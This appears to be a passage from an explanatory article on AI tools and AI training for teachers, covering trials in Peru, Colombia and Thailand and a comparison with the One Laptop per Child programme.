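Sungu thinks training teachers is part of the remedy. The Peruvian trial gives some support to this, since its teachers learned to recognise poor AI output. A course that shows teachers how to produce worksheets faster, but not how to revise them, could make the problem worse.

*Complementing Teachers* (Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales, 2026) describes an ongoing trial that combines training with an AI tool for mathematics teachers in low-income public schools in Bogotá, Colombia. The tool suggests ways to teach pupils who are at different levels in the same class. In early results, pupils whose teachers had access to the tool scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher in mathematics. These results come from a non-random group of only 29 of the 158 schools, about three months after the first tests. The final tests are due by the end of 2026, and the gain could well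 shrink.

Better evidence on courses like Thailand's should be available soon. *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* is a registered trial of a free eight-week AI course for primary and secondary teachers, which includes training in how to oversee AI. The trial was due to end in June 2026, but its results do not appear to be public. AIR's *Teaching with AI*, a study planned for the 2026–27 school year, will measure how training affects students as well as teachers.

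### One Laptop per Child

Schools have often bought technology before anyone knew whether it would help pupils. Steven Vosloo, a digital policy specialist at UNICEF, has compared the spread of AI in schools with One Laptop per Child, a worldwide effort to give schoolchildren computers. He wrote that the laptop programme had wasted money and led to poor learning, and that unguided use of AI "may actively de-skill students and teachers". Singer reported that researchers who studied hundreds of schools in Peru found the laptops improved neither pupils' academic results nor their cognitive skills.

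Other research on school computers has reached similar conclusions. Contractor and Reyes note that access to computers and the internet has not consistently raised achievement. Programs that adapt exercises to each pupil's level or give immediate feedback have done better, especially in mathematics. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales add that giving every pupil a laptop has had no effect, or a negative one, when the technology replaced ordinary teaching, but that technology that supports teachers has improved learning in several countries.

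Vosloo's comparison is partly unfair to programmes that mainly supply training. A government has to pay for each laptop whether or not pupils learn from it, while adding another teacher to an online course costs very little. If the course fails, the main loss is the teacher's time. Training is also a form of guidance, which Vosloo thinks is missing. The World Bank reports that teachers in Peru who already had access to AI tools made little use of them until they received training and support.

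But certificates, like laptops, are easy to count and give a ministry little evidence of what pupils have learned. Unlike an unused laptop, a course can also do harm if it encourages teachers to rely on poor material. Testing pupils as well as teachers is therefore important, even when the course is free.

The comparison applies much better to the Thai government's plan to lease tablets and laptops for high school pupils than to Microsoft's courses. Pupils could use these devices for Microsoft's AI lessons or to have an ordinary chatbot do their mathematics homework. In the Turkish experiment, students who practised with such a chatbot did worse in the test than those who had no AI.
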